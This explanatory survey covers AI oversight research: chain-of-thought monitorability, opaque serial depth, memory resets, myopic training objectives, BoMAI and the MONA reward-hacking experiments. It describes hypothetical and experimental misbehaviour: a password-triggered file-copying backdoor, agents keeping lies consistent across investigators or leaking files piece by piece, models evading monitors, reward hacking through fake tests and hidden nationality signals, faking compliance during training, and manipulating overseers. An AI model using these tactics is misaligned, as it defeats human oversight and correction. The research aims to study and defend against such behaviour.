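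In Chen and colleagues' model, the operator is uncertain only about the AI's goals. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) also allow for uncertainty about its abilities. They assume that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, and they consider how to reward it for being honest about both its goals and its abilities.

### Which harmful plans need memory?

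An objection to all such proposals is that an AI doesn't need memory to wait for an opportunity. Suppose its weights contain the rule "if the input includes an administrator's password, copy the files; otherwise, do the job well". The AI could follow this memoryless policy for a year before a password appeared, without remembering any earlier inputs. Resetting the AI after every session wouldn't change the rule. Testing it with fake passwords would be a better defence, as long as it couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

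Keeping a false story consistent is harder without memory. Suppose an agent has deleted a file, and three investigators question it in separate sessions. It can deny everything each time, but if it has to explain what happened to the file, it needs to give all three the same explanation. If it chose at random among ten equally plausible explanations, all three answers would match 1% of the time. They would probably match more often in practice, because the same weights tend to produce the same explanation when the questions are similar. Investigators could make matching answers less likely by wording their questions differently.

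Forgetting can also slow down a plan that requires steady progress. Suppose an agent wants to send someone a file in 1,000 pieces but can send only one piece per session. With a memory, it needs 1,000 sessions. Without one, it could pick a piece at random each time, but it would often repeat pieces and would need about 7,500 sessions on average. A memoryless agent that runs once a day and can see the date could use the date to choose the next piece and finish in 1,000 sessions. The recipient keeps the pieces, so the progress isn't lost when the agent forgets. If the plan required a long calculation that the agent couldn't write down anywhere, the agent would lose its work at every reset and never get further than it could in one session.

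An honest agent has some of the same difficulties. If someone asks it on Friday why it deleted a file on Monday, and it has no memory of Monday, it can only guess. Its answers may be as inconsistent as a liar's, so investigators can't treat inconsistency as a sign of deception. This is another reason to keep a log of what the agent did, even if the agent can't read it.

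## Proposals to keep carried reasoning in readable text

An AI system that forgets everything can't build on its own work. A different proposal lets the system carry forward any amount of information, as long as any long chain of reasoning passes through text that people can read. This restriction limits only how much planning the system can do outside that text, and leaves its memory length and objective horizon unchanged.

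Most leading language models already do roughly this by writing out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second program, the monitor, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading the chain of thought can work far better than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

### Why long reasoning has to be written down

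Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the main argument for relying on this text in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, based on how information moves through a transformer. Results pass up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. A result computed at layer 20 for one token can affect layer 21 for the next token, but it can reach layer 5 only by influencing the choice of a token, which the model then reads as input.

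If a model can do at most 100 operations in a row for each token, a calculation that requires 1,000 in a row has to pass through at least nine written tokens before the answer. Korbak and colleagues conclude that for hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. They add that people can normally understand this text because the model learned to use words from human writing. They think many of the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, probably require reasoning long enough to need a chain of thought.

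The claim about working memory follows from the architecture, but the claim about understanding is an observation about current models. The argument shows that some information must pass through the chain of thought, but nine tokens is very little text, and a reader might not be able to reconstruct the plan from it.

Models also tend to write down reasoning that they could have done silently. In experiments, models that cheated or sabotaged a task often wrote their intention in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". This may be partly because reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it, so an intention that would lower the reward if it appeared in the answer can appear in the reasoning without a penalty.

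Korbak and colleagues warn that this tendency is fragile. Training the reasoning to be short or to look harmless may teach the model to leave things out. Heavier reinforcement learning might make the text drift from ordinary English, and a new architecture might remove the need for text.

### Counting the steps between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument measurable by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through a readable step such as text. The paper measures this length in simple operations rather than layers, which would give only a rough measure because "layer" has no fixed meaning. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to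 one number. Operations that can run in parallel count as one.

The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 2.
- The second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
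- The output multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up.

A different arrangement of operations might compute the same function in fewer steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define the depth of a function $f$ as

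$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ and $P$ is a path through it from input to output. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights in the network. Without this limit, a gigantic table with an entry for every possible input could make a long calculation look short. For a model that writes, the opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between one readable point and the next.

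Finding the best circuit for a large network is probably impossible in practice, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the researchers calculated bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These figures are for the longest input each model accepts, but input length makes little difference. The bound for the smaller model is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the input adds only eight steps.

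### What recurrence does to the depth

The same method shows how the depth grows under different designs. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the number of activations per token at each layer. The last column of the table applies the formulas to a network with $L = 60$, $T = 65{,}536$ and $D = 4{,}096$. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures in that column are useful only for comparing the designs.

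| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ | 1,680 |
| Network with recurrent blocks | $O((L + T)\log D)$ | about 790,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable vectors for $K$ steps | $O(LK(\log T + \log D))$ | 16.8 million for $K = 10{,}000$ |
| Model with persistent unreadable memory | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | |

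In a transformer, the chain of unreadable computation ends each time the model produces a token. Recurrent blocks pass activations directly from one token to the next, so the chain can run the whole length of the text. Latent reasoning feeds the network's final activations back into its first layer instead of turning them into a word. With persistent memory, the model can read stored activations, work on them and store the result, lengthening the chain each time. Notes in readable text don't lengthen the chain, because it ends at each note.

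Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can keep following a model's reasoning by reading it. The Sokoban network described earlier is a small example of this concern, because researchers could read its plan only by training a probe on its activations.

### A measure that companies can apply before training

The result of the calculation depends heavily on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training pushed the text towards human language, but both checks require judgement.

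Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under their rule, a step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its outputs by imitating material that people can understand.
- The developer hasn't added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
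- The developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for something else.

A company can calculate the resulting measure, called NLS depth, from a model's design and training plan before paying for training. However, ordinary reinforcement learning never changes NLS depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. A low NLS depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but not that anyone can understand them.

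Sheffield and colleagues also count differently, treating any function of two 32-bit values as a single operation, which lets them merge several steps into one. Their bound for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490 for the same model. Bounds for different models are therefore comparable only when the same method produced them.

For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

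$$L\,(4\log_2 D + \log_2 T + 17)$$

which gives 4,860 for the 60-layer network in the table. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, Sheffield and colleagues found none with written reasoning above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use for each token. If training computation continues to grow fivefold each year and the same pattern holds, depth would grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. This is an extrapolation from open models, and companies don't publish the depth of their closed ones.

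Latent reasoning would increase the depth much faster. If the 60-layer network reasoned for 1,000 steps without producing text, its depth would go from 4,860 to almost 5 million. At 22% growth a year, the same increase would take about 34 years. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before each token, falls in between because looping multiplies its depth by the number of loops.

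Some recurrent designs are less worrying than the table suggests. Suppose each step updates a stored number $h$ by the rule $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ don't depend on $h$. Two steps together give

$$h_2 = a_2 a_1 h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

which has the same form as one step. A circuit can therefore combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and cover 65,536 steps in 16 rounds. Mamba, a recurrent design that permits a shortcut of this kind, has only a moderately higher NLS depth than a comparable transformer. The shortcut doesn't work for recurrent networks in general.

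The measure can also make a harmless design look dangerous. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeatedly rebalances small tables of 16 numbers. These operations add 12,200 steps to its longest path, though they use no learned weights and couldn't contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. They also note that the measure understates the danger when many recurrent models exchange unreadable data, because the number of models working together can grow much faster than the length of the longest chain.

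### Hiding the question from the model

Architecture can force a long calculation through text, but a model may still ignore what it has written when it chooses its answer. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by training a model to answer from its own text alone. The model reads a question and writes a short chain of thought, then has to predict the answer from that text after the question is removed.

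At the answering stage, the model is a memoryless policy whose only input is a note. The chunked reasoning described earlier restored the question after every reset because its purpose was to save computation. This proposal leaves the question out because it aims to make the note contain everything the answer depends on.

The training reward for a chain of thought $c$ is

$$\ln \pi(\text{answer} \mid c) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid c')$$

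where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the original and $c'$ is the text that the original writes for the same question. The reward is high if the new text makes the correct answer much more likely than the old text did. A penalty for departing too far from the original model's way of writing discourages private codes.

The researchers compared this method with similar training in which the model could still see the question when it answered. The figures are the percentages of correct answers:

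| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points on average, and most of the drop came from MMLU. On the addition task, the untrained model listed the numbers and guessed a total. After training, it wrote out each partial sum, which a reader can check.

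Viteri and colleagues then damaged the written reasoning, for example by deleting words. Averaged over the five tasks, the model that couldn't see the question lost about 9 percentage points more accuracy than the model that could. Some of that gap is expected, because a model that can see the question can still use it when the reasoning is damaged. In a more informative test, they gave the text to other models, including GPT-2, which is much smaller and older. As training went on, the text made the correct answer more likely for those models too, so it probably wasn't in a code that only the original model could read.

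The method makes the text contain enough information to produce the answer, but doesn't guarantee that the text describes how the model reached it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a plausible justification. They think this is unlikely in practice because the model can't solve hard problems that quickly. They tested models of around 8 billion parameters on questions with short answers, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for an agent on a long project.

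### What a model can do without writing

A model with a bound of 4,490 operations may plan far fewer than 4,490 steps ahead, because most of these operations are additions inside large sums and many of the rest may have nothing to do with the future. The 15-layer chess network described earlier appeared to look about seven moves ahead at most. But even a network of low depth can carry out a long plan that training has stored in its weights, such as a rule to copy files whenever a password appears. Following that rule takes hardly any reasoning at run time, so a monitor might find nothing suspicious to read.

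GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, suggests that models can learn to do much more with a similar depth of computation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can do half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all their test tasks.

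Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the results indicate that Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. Its evaluations also suggest that Astra, though harder to monitor, is less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

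Nobody outside the company can say how much the architecture contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer and that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that the model is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but he expects the same of a larger model without loops.

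A low depth doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning is easy to monitor, so companies also have to test the text itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive scores for legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, whether it includes the reasoning behind the answer. A model could still score well on both by writing a clear and complete but false account. To detect this, testers need cases in which they already know what the model did.

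### Why developers might give up readable reasoning

Text limits how much information a model can carry from one step to the next. The Gemma 3 models choose each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token can carry at most 18 bits. The version with 1 billion parameters represents each token internally as a vector of 1,152 16-bit numbers, which can hold 18,432 bits. A model that passed this vector forward instead of a token could in principle keep about a thousand times as much information per step, including alternatives it hadn't yet ruled out. It may not be able to use all of that capacity, but the difference gives developers a reason to try passing vectors forward.

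Some researchers are already building such systems. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe a language model that does more computation by repeating a recurrent block instead of writing more tokens. If designs like this became much cheaper to run or more capable than models that reason in text, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable could fall behind its competitors.

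Several proposals ask companies to act together, or at least to disclose what they are doing. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model. They also recommend that a company that chooses a design whose reasoning people can't monitor explain the decision in the model's published documentation. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest AI developers, recommends standard tests and asks companies to publish the results.

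Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and for outside experts to verify the figures. The experts might be able to do this without seeing the designs, by relying on interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers. Each company would also publish a policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning, explaining how it would weigh performance against monitorability.

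Companies' statements so far are less specific. OpenAI calls preserving the monitorability of its models' reasoning "a core goal of the research program", but this does not commit it to avoiding any particular architecture. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* examined disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them publishes all four indicators the paper recommends.

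A firmer commitment could rule out certain architectures or require a minimum score on monitorability tests. A rule about architecture is easier to check in advance, but it would have missed any part of Astra's decline that came from training. A minimum score addresses monitorability more directly, but companies might train their models to pass the test. One participant in the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in unreadable vectors) suggests combining an architecture rule with a commitment on test scores, perhaps a promise to publish them rather than to reach a set level.

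## Limiting the horizon through the training objective

An agent that forgets, or that reasons in readable text, may still have an incentive to work towards a distant reward. A designer can remove that incentive by changing which rewards count. In the fifty-step walk, lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 made an agent take a reward of 1 immediately instead of walking to a reward of 10, though its memory stayed the same. Distant rewards still count a little under discounting, so safety researchers have mostly looked for objectives with a definite cutoff.

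Some researchers hope that cutting off an agent's planning horizon would prevent deception. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* argues that people can't yet define deception precisely enough to forbid it, and may not be able to detect it in a very capable system. But deceiving someone usually means giving something up now for a later gain. An agent that never made such trades would have little reason to deceive, even if nobody could define deception exactly.

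### A weight for every decision and reward

Abram Demski, in *Defining Myopia*, describes objectives by how much each decision values each reward. Let $w_n(i)$ be the weight that decision $n$ gives to reward $i$, where reward $i$ is the one for decision $i$. The walk takes 50 moves and one more action to collect the 10, so three common objectives lead to these choices:

| Objective | Weight $w_n(i)$ | Choice at the start of the walk |
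|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if $i = n$, otherwise 0 | Takes the 1 |
| Episodic myopia | 1 if $i$ and $n$ are in the same episode, otherwise 0 | Walks if the episode has at least 51 steps left |
| Exponential discounting | $\gamma^{\,i-n}$ for $i \ge n$ | Walks if $\gamma$ is above about 0.955 |

Under the first two objectives, an agent's decisions can work against each other. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent with episodic myopia presses it every time, so it gets −9 in every episode after the first, whereas it would get 0 if it never pressed the button.

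Demski suggests calling an objective myopic whenever decisions made at different times disagree about how to trade off the same rewards. By that definition, an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ isn't myopic, because its later decisions make the same trade-offs as its earlier ones. Yet that agent values a reward ten steps away at only about a thousandth of an immediate one. The usual meaning, that the objective ignores everything beyond a set span, is closer to what the safety proposals need.

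A cutoff limits which rewards count but not how the agent earns them. Demski notes that a forecaster scored on one forecast at a time could still choose a self-fulfilling prediction, such as a published forecast that a bank will fail.

### A short plan, made again at every step

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that acts indefinitely but never plans more than $N$ steps ahead. At each step, the agent does the following:

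1. It adds what just happened to a record of everything it has observed and done.
2. It uses the whole record to predict how the world will respond to its actions.
3. It imagines a world that starts in the present state and ends after $N$ steps, and works out the best policy for that world.
4. It takes the first action of that policy in the real world, then starts again.

The agent's memory covers its whole life, while its objective horizon and look-ahead depth are both $N$. With $N = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes the reward of 1 at the start of the walk because it can't reach the reward of 10 within 20 actions. From 31 steps along, it can reach the 10, so it walks on. Between 20 and 30 steps along, it can't reach either reward within 20 actions and has no reason to prefer either direction. It would walk toward the 10 from the start only if $N$ were at least 51.

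Holtman claims three safety benefits. The agent won't develop new abilities that become useful only after $N$ steps, which makes its actions easier to interpret. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate effect. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness, for example with a trap that takes more than $N$ steps to close.

Short investments can add up, which weakens the first benefit. Suppose the agent gets a reward for each increase in its funds and can double them every ten steps. With $N = 20$, every doubling looks worthwhile, and after 100 steps the agent has 1,024 times as much money without ever planning more than 20 steps ahead.

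### Sealing the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, proposes a boxed myopic AI, or BoMAI. The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. It maximizes only the reward from the current episode, and it gets no more reward for that episode once the door opens.

The door ties the time limit to a physical limit. The AI could affect the outside world through the operator, but the operator would have to leave the room first. By then, nothing that happened outside could raise the AI's reward for the episode. The AI therefore has no reason to seek money or power outside, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser might eventually seek power to take control of its own rewards.

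Inside the room, the AI can plan as far ahead as the episode allows. If the whole walk were inside the room, the AI would walk to the reward of 10 in a 60-step episode, but would take the reward of 1 if it had 40 steps left. If the reward of 10 were beyond the door, it would take the reward of 1 however long the episode was. Holtman's limit moves forward with the agent, but this limit stays in place until the next episode begins.

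Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, BoMAI eventually reaches human-level intelligence and has no ambitions outside the room. The proof covers behaviour only in the limit. For earlier behaviour, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) offers only informal arguments, mainly that an agent is harmless as long as it believes that its rewards stop when the door opens. The design is also impractical to compute. The AI could still manipulate the operator within the episode, since a persuaded operator may give it a higher reward.

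### Letting an overseer look ahead

An agent that ignores the future can't do much useful long-term work unless something else guides it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer should do the looking ahead. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be later:

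$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The Bellman equation has the same form, with the discounted value of the next state in place of $r^A$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval always equalled that value, the agent would be optimal over the full horizon.

At the start of the walk, the agent can take the 1 immediately or move and earn nothing on that step. An overseer who uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and approves of the journey rates the first move at 6.05, so the agent walks. An overseer who suspects that the 10 comes from a faulty sensor can rate the first move at 0, and the agent then takes the 1. In both cases, the agent's objective covers one step and its memory is the same.

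MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the second step also reinforces the first step that made it possible. MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to influence later states and rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

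### Three tests of MONA

In the first test, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model, given the same feedback, earned less reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

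The second test involved loan applications. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model scored 1 for a rewarded decision and −1 for any other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

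The ordinary model scored higher than that, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its text. It had learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively and to use that tone in making its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

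The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got much the same result. The penalty therefore didn't cause the hidden signalling. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a grid of 16 squares. The agent got a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw this happen. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

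MONA removed cheating even when training started from a policy that always cheated. This supports the researchers' explanation that the incentives made the difference, rather than training never having come across the cheating strategy. However, all three environments were built to make cheating possible, and the two with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about long projects.

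### When approval depends on results

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval for the rewriting step on an actual outcome, the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, this time to the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to depend on whether the overseer expects an action to help, not on its actual outcome.

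In between, an overseer could approve only steps that fit a plan they could carry out themselves, which is safe but restrictive. They could also approve steps they can see are useful, even if they couldn't complete the plan themselves. Asking a prediction market would allow more strategies, but traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheating.

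Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a trained model as the overseer. The model estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of cheating, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. In the original paper's released data, the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time under MONA with perfect approval, and cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training.

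Heath's run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent had learned so little that it may not have been able to cheat, so the result doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

### Selection across episodes

Training can favour policies for their effects on later episodes, even if no single episode rewards those effects. Suppose a company trains many agents in the environment with the button, then keeps the ones with the highest total reward over ten episodes. An agent that always presses scores −80, while one that never presses scores 0. The company therefore keeps agents that don't press, even though learning within each episode favours pressing. "Never press" is a memoryless policy, so wiping the agents' memory between episodes wouldn't stop the selection from favouring it.

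Krueger (2020) tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. According to *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how myopic training could fail, adding an outer loop of this kind sometimes made the learners non-myopic, and Q-learners were sometimes non-myopic without one. One possible fix is to move learners between environments, so that they rarely inherit the effects of their own past behaviour. Krueger found that this worked in simple tests but not well in simulated content recommendation.

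A designer can reduce the problem by never choosing between agents based on linked episodes. This is hard to do completely because engineers also compare versions of a system when they adjust its settings. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that this selection may be too weak to matter, but nobody has measured it.

### A myopic objective can produce a far-sighted policy

The training objective determines which behaviour earns reward, but several internal goals can produce the same behaviour. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an AI rewarded each day for the stamps it collected that day. The AI could learn the goal "collect stamps until midnight" or the goal "collect stamps". The second is simpler, and training can't correct it as long as both lead to the same actions.

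A far-sighted goal could even help an agent do well in training. Suppose training rewards collecting stamps of every colour, but the agent wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it ignores the other colours and loses reward, so training changes it. If it cares about blue stamps next year, it may collect every colour for now to avoid being changed. Farquhar and colleagues accept that although MONA removes an incentive for multi-step cheating, it can't guarantee that the policy won't cheat. Removing the incentive still matters because training then tends to weaken any far-sighted behaviour that reduces reward at the current step.

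Forgetting which step it is on can make a myopic agent act as if it cared about the future, because it may already be in that future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now but reduces the reward of every agent acting after step 1,000 by 10. A myopic agent that knows it is at step 5 presses the button. If it doesn't know the step and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000, it doesn't press it. A clock or a memory would remove the uncertainty.

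*LCDT* proposes changing how the agent reasons, so that when it chooses an action, it assumes the action can't affect any later decision, whether by a person or by itself. The agent then has no reason to mislead an overseer, but it also has no reason to ask someone to open a door. The method also requires the agent to correctly identify which parts of the world make decisions.

### Whose long-term aims?

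An overseer who rewards actions for their expected consequences may teach the agent to pursue those consequences. *Non-myopia stories*, which credits the argument to Richard Ngo, describes an AI that adds features to a program. A person rates each feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. The AI may learn to predict this number itself and choose the feature that scores highest. It then plans for growth over months, which increases its look-ahead depth, even though each episode still ends with the rating and its objective horizon has not changed.

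According to the MONA paper, the AI gains from a plan only when the overseer also expects it to work. The AI has no reason to prepare a strategy that the overseer wouldn't understand, because the preparation would earn no approval. This limits the AI to plans that make sense to people, but some of those plans are bad.

The AI can also try to change what the overseer thinks. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers an AI that writes a novel full of propaganda for itself. The novel may persuade an overseer who reads it, but the overseer can't judge it properly without reading it. Farquhar and colleagues class this kind of manipulation as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't address. MONA also doesn't stop a model from writing code that contains the expected answers to a test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists this among the ways current agents often cheat.

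### What a short horizon costs

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) constructs small problems in which a short horizon leads to very bad choices. In one, the agent chooses at each of $H+1$ steps between a greedy action that earns 1 and a patient one that earns nothing. If it has ever chosen the greedy action, it receives a penalty of $M$ at the end. With $H = 9$ and $M = 100$, always being greedy earns 10 under the short objective, which leaves out the penalty, but −90 in total. The patient policy earns 0. Increasing $M$ can make the loss arbitrarily large.

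In another problem, the first action determines whether the agent gets a reward at the end. The learner is trained on recordings cut into short pieces, none of which contains both the action and the reward. The pieces look the same whichever action came first, so the learner can't determine which first action is better, however much data it has.

These examples show possible outcomes, which may not be typical. Nidadala and Guthi themselves cite evidence that shorter horizons can make learning from recorded data work better on difficult tasks. Lengthening the horizon can also make an agent do worse. In an example from *MONA*, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

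The greedy agent's problem is also a safety problem, because an agent that ignores the distant future ignores distant harm. Under MONA, an overseer who knows about the penalty can give the greedy action a lower rating. If the overseer doesn't know, the agent won't learn about it, because MONA doesn't train on final results. The agent would also miss good strategies that no person foresees, such as move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't reliably judge.

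### Forgetting and myopia compared

A myopic objective removes an agent's reasons to prepare for the future, whereas a ban on memory removes its information about the past, so the two restrictions affect different plans. In the table, the forgetful agent has a long objective horizon but keeps nothing between steps. The myopic agent remembers everything but is trained only on the reward for its current step, with no approval added.

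| Plan | Forgetful agent | Myopic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Walk fifty steps to a larger reward | Still does it | Has no reason to set out |
| Pay to read a sign for use at a later junction | Can't use what it read, unless it leaves itself a mark | Could remember the sign, but has no reason to pay |
| Leave a note for a later step | Has a reason to, if it can write | Has no reason to |
| Copy files whenever a password appears | Still does it if the rule is in its weights | Learns to do it only if copying earns an immediate reward |

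The third row is important because notes are the main way around a ban on memory. In the loan experiment, a small example of this, the designers had already removed the relevant memory by hiding the original application from the model when it made its decision. Under ordinary training, the model wrote the missing information into its summary. MONA prevented this without limiting memory further.

Memory may still need to be restricted when the training objective is myopic, because training could produce a far-sighted policy anyway. Resetting the agent can then disrupt plans that depend on a consistent story or a long private calculation. A designer can combine both methods by resetting the agent between tasks and using MONA within each one. The agent should be told the date and its place in the task, so that resets don't leave it with the uncertainty that kept the myopic agent from pressing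 the button.
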